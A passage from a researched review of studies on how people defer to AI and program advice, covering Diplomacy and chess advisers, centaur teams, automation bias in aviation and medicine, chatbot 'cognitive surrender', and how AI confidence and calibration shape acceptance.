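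In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested a program that advises players of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, write down their moves in secret and then reveal them all at once. They built the program, PHOLUS, from Cicero, an AI system made by Meta that plays the game very well. PHOLUS showed players the moves and messages that Cicero would have chosen in their place. In 12 games with 41 players, the researchers randomly gave each player move advice, message advice, both or neither on each turn.

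Novices, who had never played before, accepted 32.6 per cent of the move advice, and experienced players accepted 6.4 per cent. Both groups accepted few of the suggested messages (6.3 and 3.4 per cent).

The advice seems to have helped, but the evidence is limited. Gu and colleagues estimated how each kind of advice related to the number of supply centres (territories that count as points) that players gained or lost in a turn. Players did best with both kinds of advice. Having none had a slightly negative coefficient, about −0.05 centres a turn, and message advice alone was associated with worse results. In five games in which novices received both kinds, only one player was eliminated early, although three or four usually are in a single game. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with.

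These estimates compare turns with and without advice, so they do not measure what players gained by following it. Players could also learn from suggestions they rejected. The acceptance rates do not distinguish between good and bad advice, so the veterans' rate of 6.4 per cent does not necessarily mean that they followed too few suggestions. Earlier research on Cicero found that its moves were close to optimal but that people communicated better. PHOLUS also sometimes recommended attacking a player whom its user wanted as an ally.

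One player had a good reason to ignore a message that PHOLUS suggested. Playing as Italy, they had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. PHOLUS suggested telling Russia that the attack had been a misunderstanding of sorts. The player instead asked Turkey for support, got it and held Warsaw.

In an online experiment reported in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) also found that people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI system's advice less. They concluded that explanations are vital for experts but may be overrated for novices. One plausible reason is that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may have to trust the explanation as well as the advice.

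### Help within easy reach

In *Checkmate! The willingness to accept computer aid*, Emmen (2015) gave 29 people six chess puzzles each and offered 25 euros to whoever scored best. They had no help on two puzzles, and on two others a computer assistant showed a suggested move beside the board. On the last two, they could ask the assistant to solve the puzzle, but could not see its move before committing to it. The assistant always chose a good move but never the quickest route to checkmate, so anyone who used its move failed the puzzle.

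Participants played the visible suggestion 59 per cent of the time (38 per cent on the easier puzzle and 79 per cent on the harder one). When they could instead ask the assistant to solve the puzzle, they did so only about a quarter of the time. Emmen's totals imply that people found the best move in 35 of 58 attempts without help, 19 of 58 when they could ask for a solution, and 13 of 58 when they saw a suggestion. The puzzles differed between conditions, which may explain part of the gap, although participants rated them about equally difficult.

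Emmen did not ask people for an answer before they saw the suggestion, so some of this apparently harmful deference may have been agreement. The figure of 79 per cent overstates how many deferred on the harder puzzle, because some people said the suggestion had confirmed a move they already had in mind. Others said they had not known which move was best and had let the computer decide. Twenty of the 29 said they preferred no assistance, but this preference was unrelated to how often they used it.

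A 12-week chess training study showed a different drawback of relying on a program. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes the study, for which Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited more than 200 chess students. All of them received automatic tips at key moments in their training games. A randomly chosen group could also click a button for help at any time. Poulidis writes in *Research platform overview* that the button revealed a move.

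Students with the help button played better during training but learned less. When the researchers tested everyone without help, the students with the button had improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent. Asking for help reduced learning when a problem was hard but within the student's reach, and made little difference when it was very easy or very difficult. Students with the button also played 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made their success feel less like their own.

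The students knew they were relying on the program too much, yet their requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. This happened with both beginners and advanced players. Having a button to request help reduced learning less among students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even the most motivated students learned less with the button than without it.

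A student can be right to trust the program's move and still be worse off for having asked for it, so even good advice could cause this loss.

### Taking back control

People who share a task with a program can also change how much they leave to it as they go along. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, using a version of *hand-and-brain* chess, in which one partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The 21 participants could choose either role on every turn, and a program took the other.

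The program was Maia, which imitates human play, set to a rating of 1500. Participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200, so some were stronger than their partner. The participants knew that it was a program but not how strong it was.

Before the games, 14 of the 21 players said that with a stronger partner they would rather be the hand and let the partner pick the piece. With a weaker or equal partner, 13 preferred to be the brain and name the piece themselves. During the games they switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control because it limited the damage the program could do. One player began to restrict the program after one of its early moves lost a knight. Another could not make sense of the program's moves and became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose.

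Uncertainty did not always make players more cautious. One player could not tell how good the program's moves were and kept relying on it for that reason, thinking it might be looking further ahead. Another player inferred sabotage from the same lack of evidence.

Moves after a switch were worse, losing 79 centipawns on average, compared with 60 when players kept the same role. Taking or giving up control may not have caused the errors, because players looked around the board more before they switched, which may mean they were already confused about the position.

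### Human–engine teams

The evidence that a person could improve on an engine's choices was better twenty years ago. In 1998, Kasparov introduced *advanced chess*, in which each player consults an engine during the game. *Freestyle* tournaments later admitted people, engines and any combination of the two. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that teams of people and engines, known as *centaurs*, consistently took first place in eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although engines were already stronger than any human. The human members made the final decisions and said it was important to know where their engine was weak.

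*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine-only tournaments. The data covered 3,281 competitions, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*. Once players had engines, their own chess strength apparently no longer predicted how well they did. Players still differed in how well they selected, tuned and managed engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to strength at ordinary chess.

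Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study how a team can tell which partner to rely on in a given position, and how much skill at chess helps with that. Each team paired Maia, here at a rating of 1900, with a version of Leela Chess Zero. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between their suggestions. The researchers first gave Maia a partner of similar strength, and played the team against a weak setting of Stockfish:

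| Who chose the moves | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with Stockfish as manager | 48–50% |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 54% |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate how each choice would turn out | 80% |

The last manager could not exist in a real game, because it used exact knowledge of how the opponent would reply. It shows how much the team could have gained by always choosing the better of the two suggestions.

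The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and kept Maia the same. With a moderate gap in strength, both realistic managers still did slightly better than Leela alone, but with the two larger gaps neither did. The manager that could simulate the outcome still improved on Leela, so Maia must sometimes have had the better move. The realistic managers could not tell when, just as the club player cannot tell when her own move is better than her engine's.

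Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a review of experiments which found that teams of people and AI systems did better on average than the people alone, but no better than the stronger partner alone. They argue that when a program is much stronger than a person, someone who changes its moves has many more chances to make them worse than to improve them. A person may still be useful in deciding what the program should aim for, or which program to use.

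### What professionals learned from programs

Professional players cannot consult a program during a serious game, but they can study with one beforehand. Gu and colleagues note that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, later changed how professionals play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong program to assess 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and the quality of these new moves rose.

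*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 moves that professional Go players made before and after the release of a strong Go program. Players made fewer and smaller errors afterwards, and the improvement was greatest early in the game.

It is hard to tell from such records whether players understood the new moves or copied them. Early positions recur from game to game, so a professional can memorise a program's answers to them, and copying could explain the large improvement in the opening. But calculation helps people least in the opening, so better general principles could have the same effect. A player who had only memorised moves would not know how to respond once the opponent left the familiar sequence.

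Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a chess study that tested understanding more directly. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and kept those that were absent from human games and seemed teachable. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts. The grandmasters did better after studying these positions, which suggests that strong players can learn more from a program than a list of moves. The study had only four participants, so it provides little evidence of how many others could do the same.

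### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. Bouacida and colleagues counted only cases in which the player and the adviser disagreed, while Emmen also counted people who would have played the suggested move anyway. In the Diplomacy study, PHOLUS produced new advice whenever a player sent a message, so players who negotiated a lot probably received more suggestions than they could have followed.

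Players' prior judgement probably matters too. The tournament players in Lebanon had already written down an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it, whereas Emmen's participants saw the suggestion along with the puzzle. However, Bouacida and colleagues point out that advice shown first can also push people towards an answer slightly different from it, and that it is unclear which order makes people take more advice. In Diplomacy, the veterans had plans and experience to set against the program's suggestions, and the novices had little of either.

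None of these experiments gave the same players the same advice from a person and from an engine, so the effect of the adviser's identity remains uncertain. Bouacida and colleagues chose human advisers partly because chess players have long treated engine analysis as the gold standard. Their participants might have deferred to Stockfish more often than to the master.

The incentives in Lebanon were weak. Bouacida and colleagues picked one of each player's 40 answers at random and paid 10 dollars if it was correct, so each correct answer was worth 25 cents on average. A little pride in one's own judgement could outweigh that amount. Players might take advice more seriously with a tournament at stake, but nobody in these studies was in that position.

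Advice also varied in what people had to do or give up to get it. Emmen's visible suggestion appeared without a request, and participants could inspect it before deciding. To have the assistant solve a puzzle, they had to give up the choice without seeing the move, and far fewer did so. In the training programme, a student could see a good move by clicking a button, but the resulting loss in learning became visible only weeks later, when the button was gone.

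## Automation bias and gaps in expertise

Many pilots, doctors and office workers see a program's advice whether or not they ask for it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept such advice without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a standard definition in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to errors of *commission*, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation that other available information contradicts, and errors of *omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

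A doctor who prescribes by computer makes an error of commission by withholding a safe drug when the software wrongly warns against it, and an error of omission by missing a dangerous dose when the software gives no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed medicines with simulated software. In simple cases, correct support reduced errors of omission by 38 per cent compared with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 33 per cent. The students also accepted between half and two-thirds of the false alarms.

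Automation bias is easy to confuse with reasonable trust. A pilot who has seconds to act and follows an alarm that is nearly always right acts reasonably, even if the alarm is false this time. She shows automation bias if she had time to check another instrument that would have revealed the false alarm, but did not.

Laziness can also look like deference. People who do not care about the outcome may accept whatever a program recommends without believing that it knows better. Researchers can test for this by paying for correct answers, which should change the behaviour of people who were just not making an effort. They can also ask people for their reasons. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student expressed deference when explaining why they would consider an AI system's suggestion to change part of their project. The student did not trust the system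 completely, but said "it has better knowledge than me".

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the program make a mistake. The same doctor might show both tendencies, rejecting a good diagnostic suggestion in one case and overlooking a tumour in another because the program did not flag it.

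### From cockpits to chatbots

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons in response to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had a program that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the program sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

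The program failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the program missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the program gave instructions that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, students with the program responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7.

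Skitka then tested whether people follow programs because they consider them better informed. She gave people written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear reactor, in which a computer and ordinary gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. People showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and believing the program instead. If so, many of their errors were lapses of attention, not deference. But the two are hard to separate, because students who felt the program was there to take responsibility for the monitoring made more errors, and some of them may have decided in advance to leave it to the program.

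Trained pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of the research, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and teams as well as individuals.

Unlike with cockpit aids, people usually choose when to consult a chatbot. They also often have nothing like a cockpit gauge to check its answer against, so the only way to check it may be to work out the answer themselves.

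### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator for one part of a problem while continuing to think about the rest.

Three experiments tested people on puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. The best-known puzzle asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five cents. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such puzzles. About a third of them worked alone, and the others could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong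 answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it. People with access were more confident than people who worked alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

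The 79.8 per cent follow rate overstates how often people deferred, because the wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to give anyway. People who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. If wrong advice made a difference only when people consulted the chatbot, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528).

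The experiment recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so it is weaker evidence that they gave the advice little scrutiny. Someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would look the same in the data as someone who copied the answer. Participants may also have known that chatbots usually solve short puzzles, and they could not have known that Shaw and Nave had tampered with this chatbot.

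The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42.3 per cent of it, compared with 20.0 per cent for the other participants. The paid group also followed slightly more of the correct advice (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. This suggests that some participants in the first experiment would have caught the chatbot's mistakes if they had tried harder or received feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

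Time pressure had less effect on how people treated advice. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy, but there was no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect described in its title, but the AI in that study was almost always wrong, and a reliable one might have a different effect.

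### Losses to the follower and to others

Wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzles harmed only the person who took it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied a game played for money in which a bad choice could also hurt someone else. They had described their plan for the study in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). One player decides whether to keep a sum of money or hand all of it to a partner. If the player hands it over, the experimenters triple it, and the partner either keeps everything or returns half. Players change partners every round. In one round, the player receives advice based on the new partner's past decisions, which the experimenters attribute to either an AI system or a human expert.

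Suppose the sum is 10. If the player hands it over, the partner receives 30 and may return 15. Handing it over is profitable on average only if the partner has more than a two-thirds chance (10/15) of returning half. If the partner has nearly always returned half and the player follows advice to keep the money, the player gives up a likely profit of 5, and the partner gets nothing instead of 15.

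Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied too much on advice merely because they knew an AI had generated it. They followed it even when it contradicted the evidence and their own assessment, often leaving themselves and others worse off. This is closer to evidence of harmful deference than Shaw and Nave's result, because these people acted against their own view. Under the published plan, players received advice only once, so they could not have learned from the game that it was reliable. They may still have believed from experience elsewhere that AI systems give good advice.

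*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, did not find the same preference for AI. In a simplified version of the game, 71 participants followed advice about equally often whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from another participant. This is weak evidence against the original result, because Voorter had calculated that the study needed at least 104 participants, and most of the 71 were students who took part for course credit.

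### When following a flawed system pays

People who make a mistake by following a system may still have been right to rely on it. Suppose that a clerk would decide 70 out of 100 insurance claims correctly by herself and that her software decides 90 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, always following the software will introduce 7 new mistakes and prevent 27 of hers. A researcher who looked only at cases of wrong advice would see the 7 new mistakes and none of the 27 prevented ones.

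If all mistakes are equally harmful, the clerk would do no better or worse by relying on software that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, because that is her own error rate.

Real people follow some advice and reject some. If they are right in a share *c* of cases with correct advice, *w* with wrong advice and *n* with no advice, they break even when the share of wrong advice is

(*c* − *n*) / (*c* − *w*)

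For Shaw and Nave's participants, this gives:

| Participants | Right without chatbot | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 64% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 69% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% |

In the first experiment, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. Those who received payment and feedback did much better on their own, so they had less to gain from good advice, and a chatbot that was wrong half the time did not help them.

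These break-even figures are probably too high for most real decisions. They assume that people would trust the chatbot just as much if it were wrong more often. The wrong advice also matched mistakes that many people would have made anyway, so it did less harm than a more unusual error would have.

A similar calculation for Skitka's flight simulator gives a break-even failure rate of only about 20 per cent. The program raised students' accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. The loss was large because students without the program responded correctly to nearly all of the events where it failed. Its actual failure rate was 12 per cent, so students were better off with it. But they would have scored about 95 out of 100 instead of 89 if they had handled its failures as well as students without it did.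 People can therefore benefit from using a system and still lose accuracy by not checking it.

### Whether expertise protects

Three kinds of expertise might protect people: skill at the task, knowledge of how AI systems fail, and ability close to that of the system advising them.

Skill at the task partly protects people from being misled by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience assessed about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists assessed about 20 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones about 25 per cent, and very experienced ones about 45 per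 cent.

People with less skill also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an AI model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased.

Experts can make the opposite mistake and give advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

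Knowing about AI may help less than one would expect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent, and the others averaged 84.9 per cent.

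After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. All the doctors had received the training, so the trial cannot show whether it protected them. No group worked without ChatGPT, so it is also unclear whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) covered a much wider range of knowledge about AI. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an aircraft identification exercise. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI could therefore make some people trust it more.

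Researchers can study the gap between person and system separately from the person's skill by giving similar people systems of different quality. Dell'Acqua (2022) did this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, with 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 CVs. Recruiters with a better AI system were less accurate than those with a worse one. They spent less time on the CVs and more often chose the candidate the system recommended. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, so in this case skill at the task did not protect people from relying too much on a good system.

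However, a wide gap in expertise does not always lead people to defer, as the physicians with GPT-4 showed. The difficulty of checking the advice may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer when the system's output is harder to verify.

People may also lose skills they stop using. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had come to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop.

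The evidence that AI can help doctors is stronger than the evidence that relying on it harms them. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening detected 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and that it does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

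### Explanations and other remedies

An explanation should help if it is easier to check than the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists received no AI advice. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or at the top of a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified.

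Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The gains from a diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and a ranked list (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it was at the top of a list, 63 to 80 per cent of the time.

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did little to help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses. They followed about 30 per cent of them, compared with 25 to 31 per cent when they saw a bare diagnosis. Radiologists' better results with step-by-step reasoning may partly be because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65 per cent when it ranked several. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong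 in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but they still found an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

Explanations can also lead people to rely more on AI advice when they should not, as they did in the experiment reported in *Raising the Stakes* (2024).

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), designs that do this, or that otherwise interrupt automatic acceptance, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three such designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who did not enjoy effortful thinking. Committing first may also make people cling to their own answers, as the tournament players in Lebanon perhaps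 did.

Researchers have had some success with other ways to make people think. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that people judge claims better when a system presents its assessment as a question. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the system gave people reasons against its own recommendation when their trust was high, and they relied less on wrong advice. Slowing the interaction down also reduced overreliance, but it did not help people who were ignoring good advice.

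Skitka tested several simpler remedies in a second flight experiment with 144 students. Students who learned about errors of commission and omission beforehand made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the program's instructions, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and giving the pilot a co-pilot had no clear effect. None of these measures reduced errors of omission. A reminder that appears with an instruction cannot help when the program misses an event and gives no instruction.

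A sense of responsibility may reduce automation bias, but it seems hard to create. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable, however, had no significant effect.

Telling people how good the system is can be more useful. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. Their performance recovered when they learned how accurate the adviser was. People with a good adviser did better whether or not they knew its accuracy.

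## How apparent confidence changes what people accept

People tend to accept more of a system's answers when it sounds sure, even if the answers are the same. Yet how sure a system sounds is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Accuracy and calibration

A system can be accurate without being well calibrated, because its stated confidence may not match how often it is right. Each of these three invented systems answers 100 questions and gets 80 right:

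| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 50 | 48 (96%) | none |
| A | 64% | 50 | 32 (64%) | none |
| B | 99% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 19 points |
| C | 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | none |

Someone who believed B's stated confidence would expect one mistake in 100 answers but get 20. Researchers often summarise such gaps with a measure called *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The error is 0.19 for B and zero for A and C.

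C is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help anyone decide which of its answers to trust. That requires *discrimination*, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for B and C, which is no better than chance, and 0.75 for A.

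*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a real case that resembles B. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to pick out puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions, and it chose the right piece 53 per cent of the time. The probabilities it computed for its choices averaged 97 per cent. When the researchers separately asked it how likely each piece was to be the intended one, its confidence in the same choices averaged 55 per cent. Using these answers instead of the computed probabilities lowered the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15, with no change in the choices or their accuracy.

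Calibration can also depend on the kind of question. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which chatbots judged their own reliability poorly on questions about future events, such as who would win the next Academy Awards. One of the researchers expected a chatbot with web access would have had no such trouble if asked for the population of London.

### What makes a system seem sure

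Chatbot users usually see only text, so they have to infer the model's confidence from its wording. With many models, the wording reveals little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key detail missing. About 44 per cent of the answers the models attempted were wrong, and three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unhedged ones. So a reader who saw no hedge should have lowered their estimate of the chance of error only from 44 to 40 per cent.

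Asking a model for a numerical confidence rating does not always help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' confidence ratings for their own explanations averaged 94 per cent, whether the explanations were good or bad.

Long, fluent answers can seem authoritative, and so can answers with references. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when the cited sources only weakly support the answer.

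A chess engine's score of +0.73 is an estimate of how good the position is, and does not show how likely that estimate is to change with a deeper search. But the score can seem confident because it is given to a hundredth of a pawn. An exact price can similarly suggest that a seller knows the market. Moves can seem confident too, and Kasparov reportedly took one program's odd move as a sign of deep calculation.

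A fast reply may also make a system seem sure, though none of the experiments described below varied the speed of the answers.

AI's reputation also affects what people accept. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, people relied too much on a poor adviser partly because they expected too much of AI. Poelitz and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

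### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so the model nearly always got them wrong. From the second experiment onwards, participants saw answers the researchers had stored in advance. One stated flatly that the figurehead on the pirate ship in an Asterix film was a crocodile.

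In the second experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, and people with it 3 per cent. In the third, participants' average confidence in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. Across the experiments, people who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it. They answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that would have been correct.

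Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. In the fourth experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Among people with the AI, payment raised "I don't know" answers from 2 to 8 per cent and correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent. Paid participants without the AI answered "I don't know" to 41 per cent of the questions and got 27 per cent right. Under these rules, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it. The results were similar in the fifth experiment, where the AI's answers appeared without participants asking for them.

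This deference was costly, but answering was reasonable given what participants believed. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile with a better than 50 per cent chance of being right, and paid participants with the AI in the third experiment reported an average confidence of 74. They were far too confident, but they could not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Leading chatbots often answered five of the six questions correctly, so someone used to them had some reason to expect good answers.

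The experiments do not show that assertive wording caused the effect. The stored answers expressed no doubt, but the researchers did not compare them with versions that did. People with no answer of their own might have accepted any specific suggestion. Cognitive surrender, as Shaw and Nave describe it, could also occur with a hedged answer.

AI advice does not always make people more confident in themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who received advice on writing plans ended up more confident in the AI than people who received none, but no more confident in themselves. Those who relied on the advice more tended to gain confidence in both themselves and the AI.

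### Changing only the wording

Testing whether confident wording itself affects people requires keeping the answers the same and changing only how sure they sound. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. People relied on the answer 96 per cent of the time when it began "I am certain it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 responses per phrase. The task used no real model output, so participants probably had little to go on except the phrase.

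In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took real answers from three models and had the models express each one as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. The 179 participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates rose with each step in expressed certainty for all three models.

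Longer explanations also raised people's estimates, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The versions in that experiment sometimes differed in more than wording. When the researchers prompted a model to express doubt, its answers sometimes included invented reasons for doubt. One answer began with the concern that two carts that stick together in a collision might be moving in different directions, but ended with the correct conclusion that they have the same velocity.

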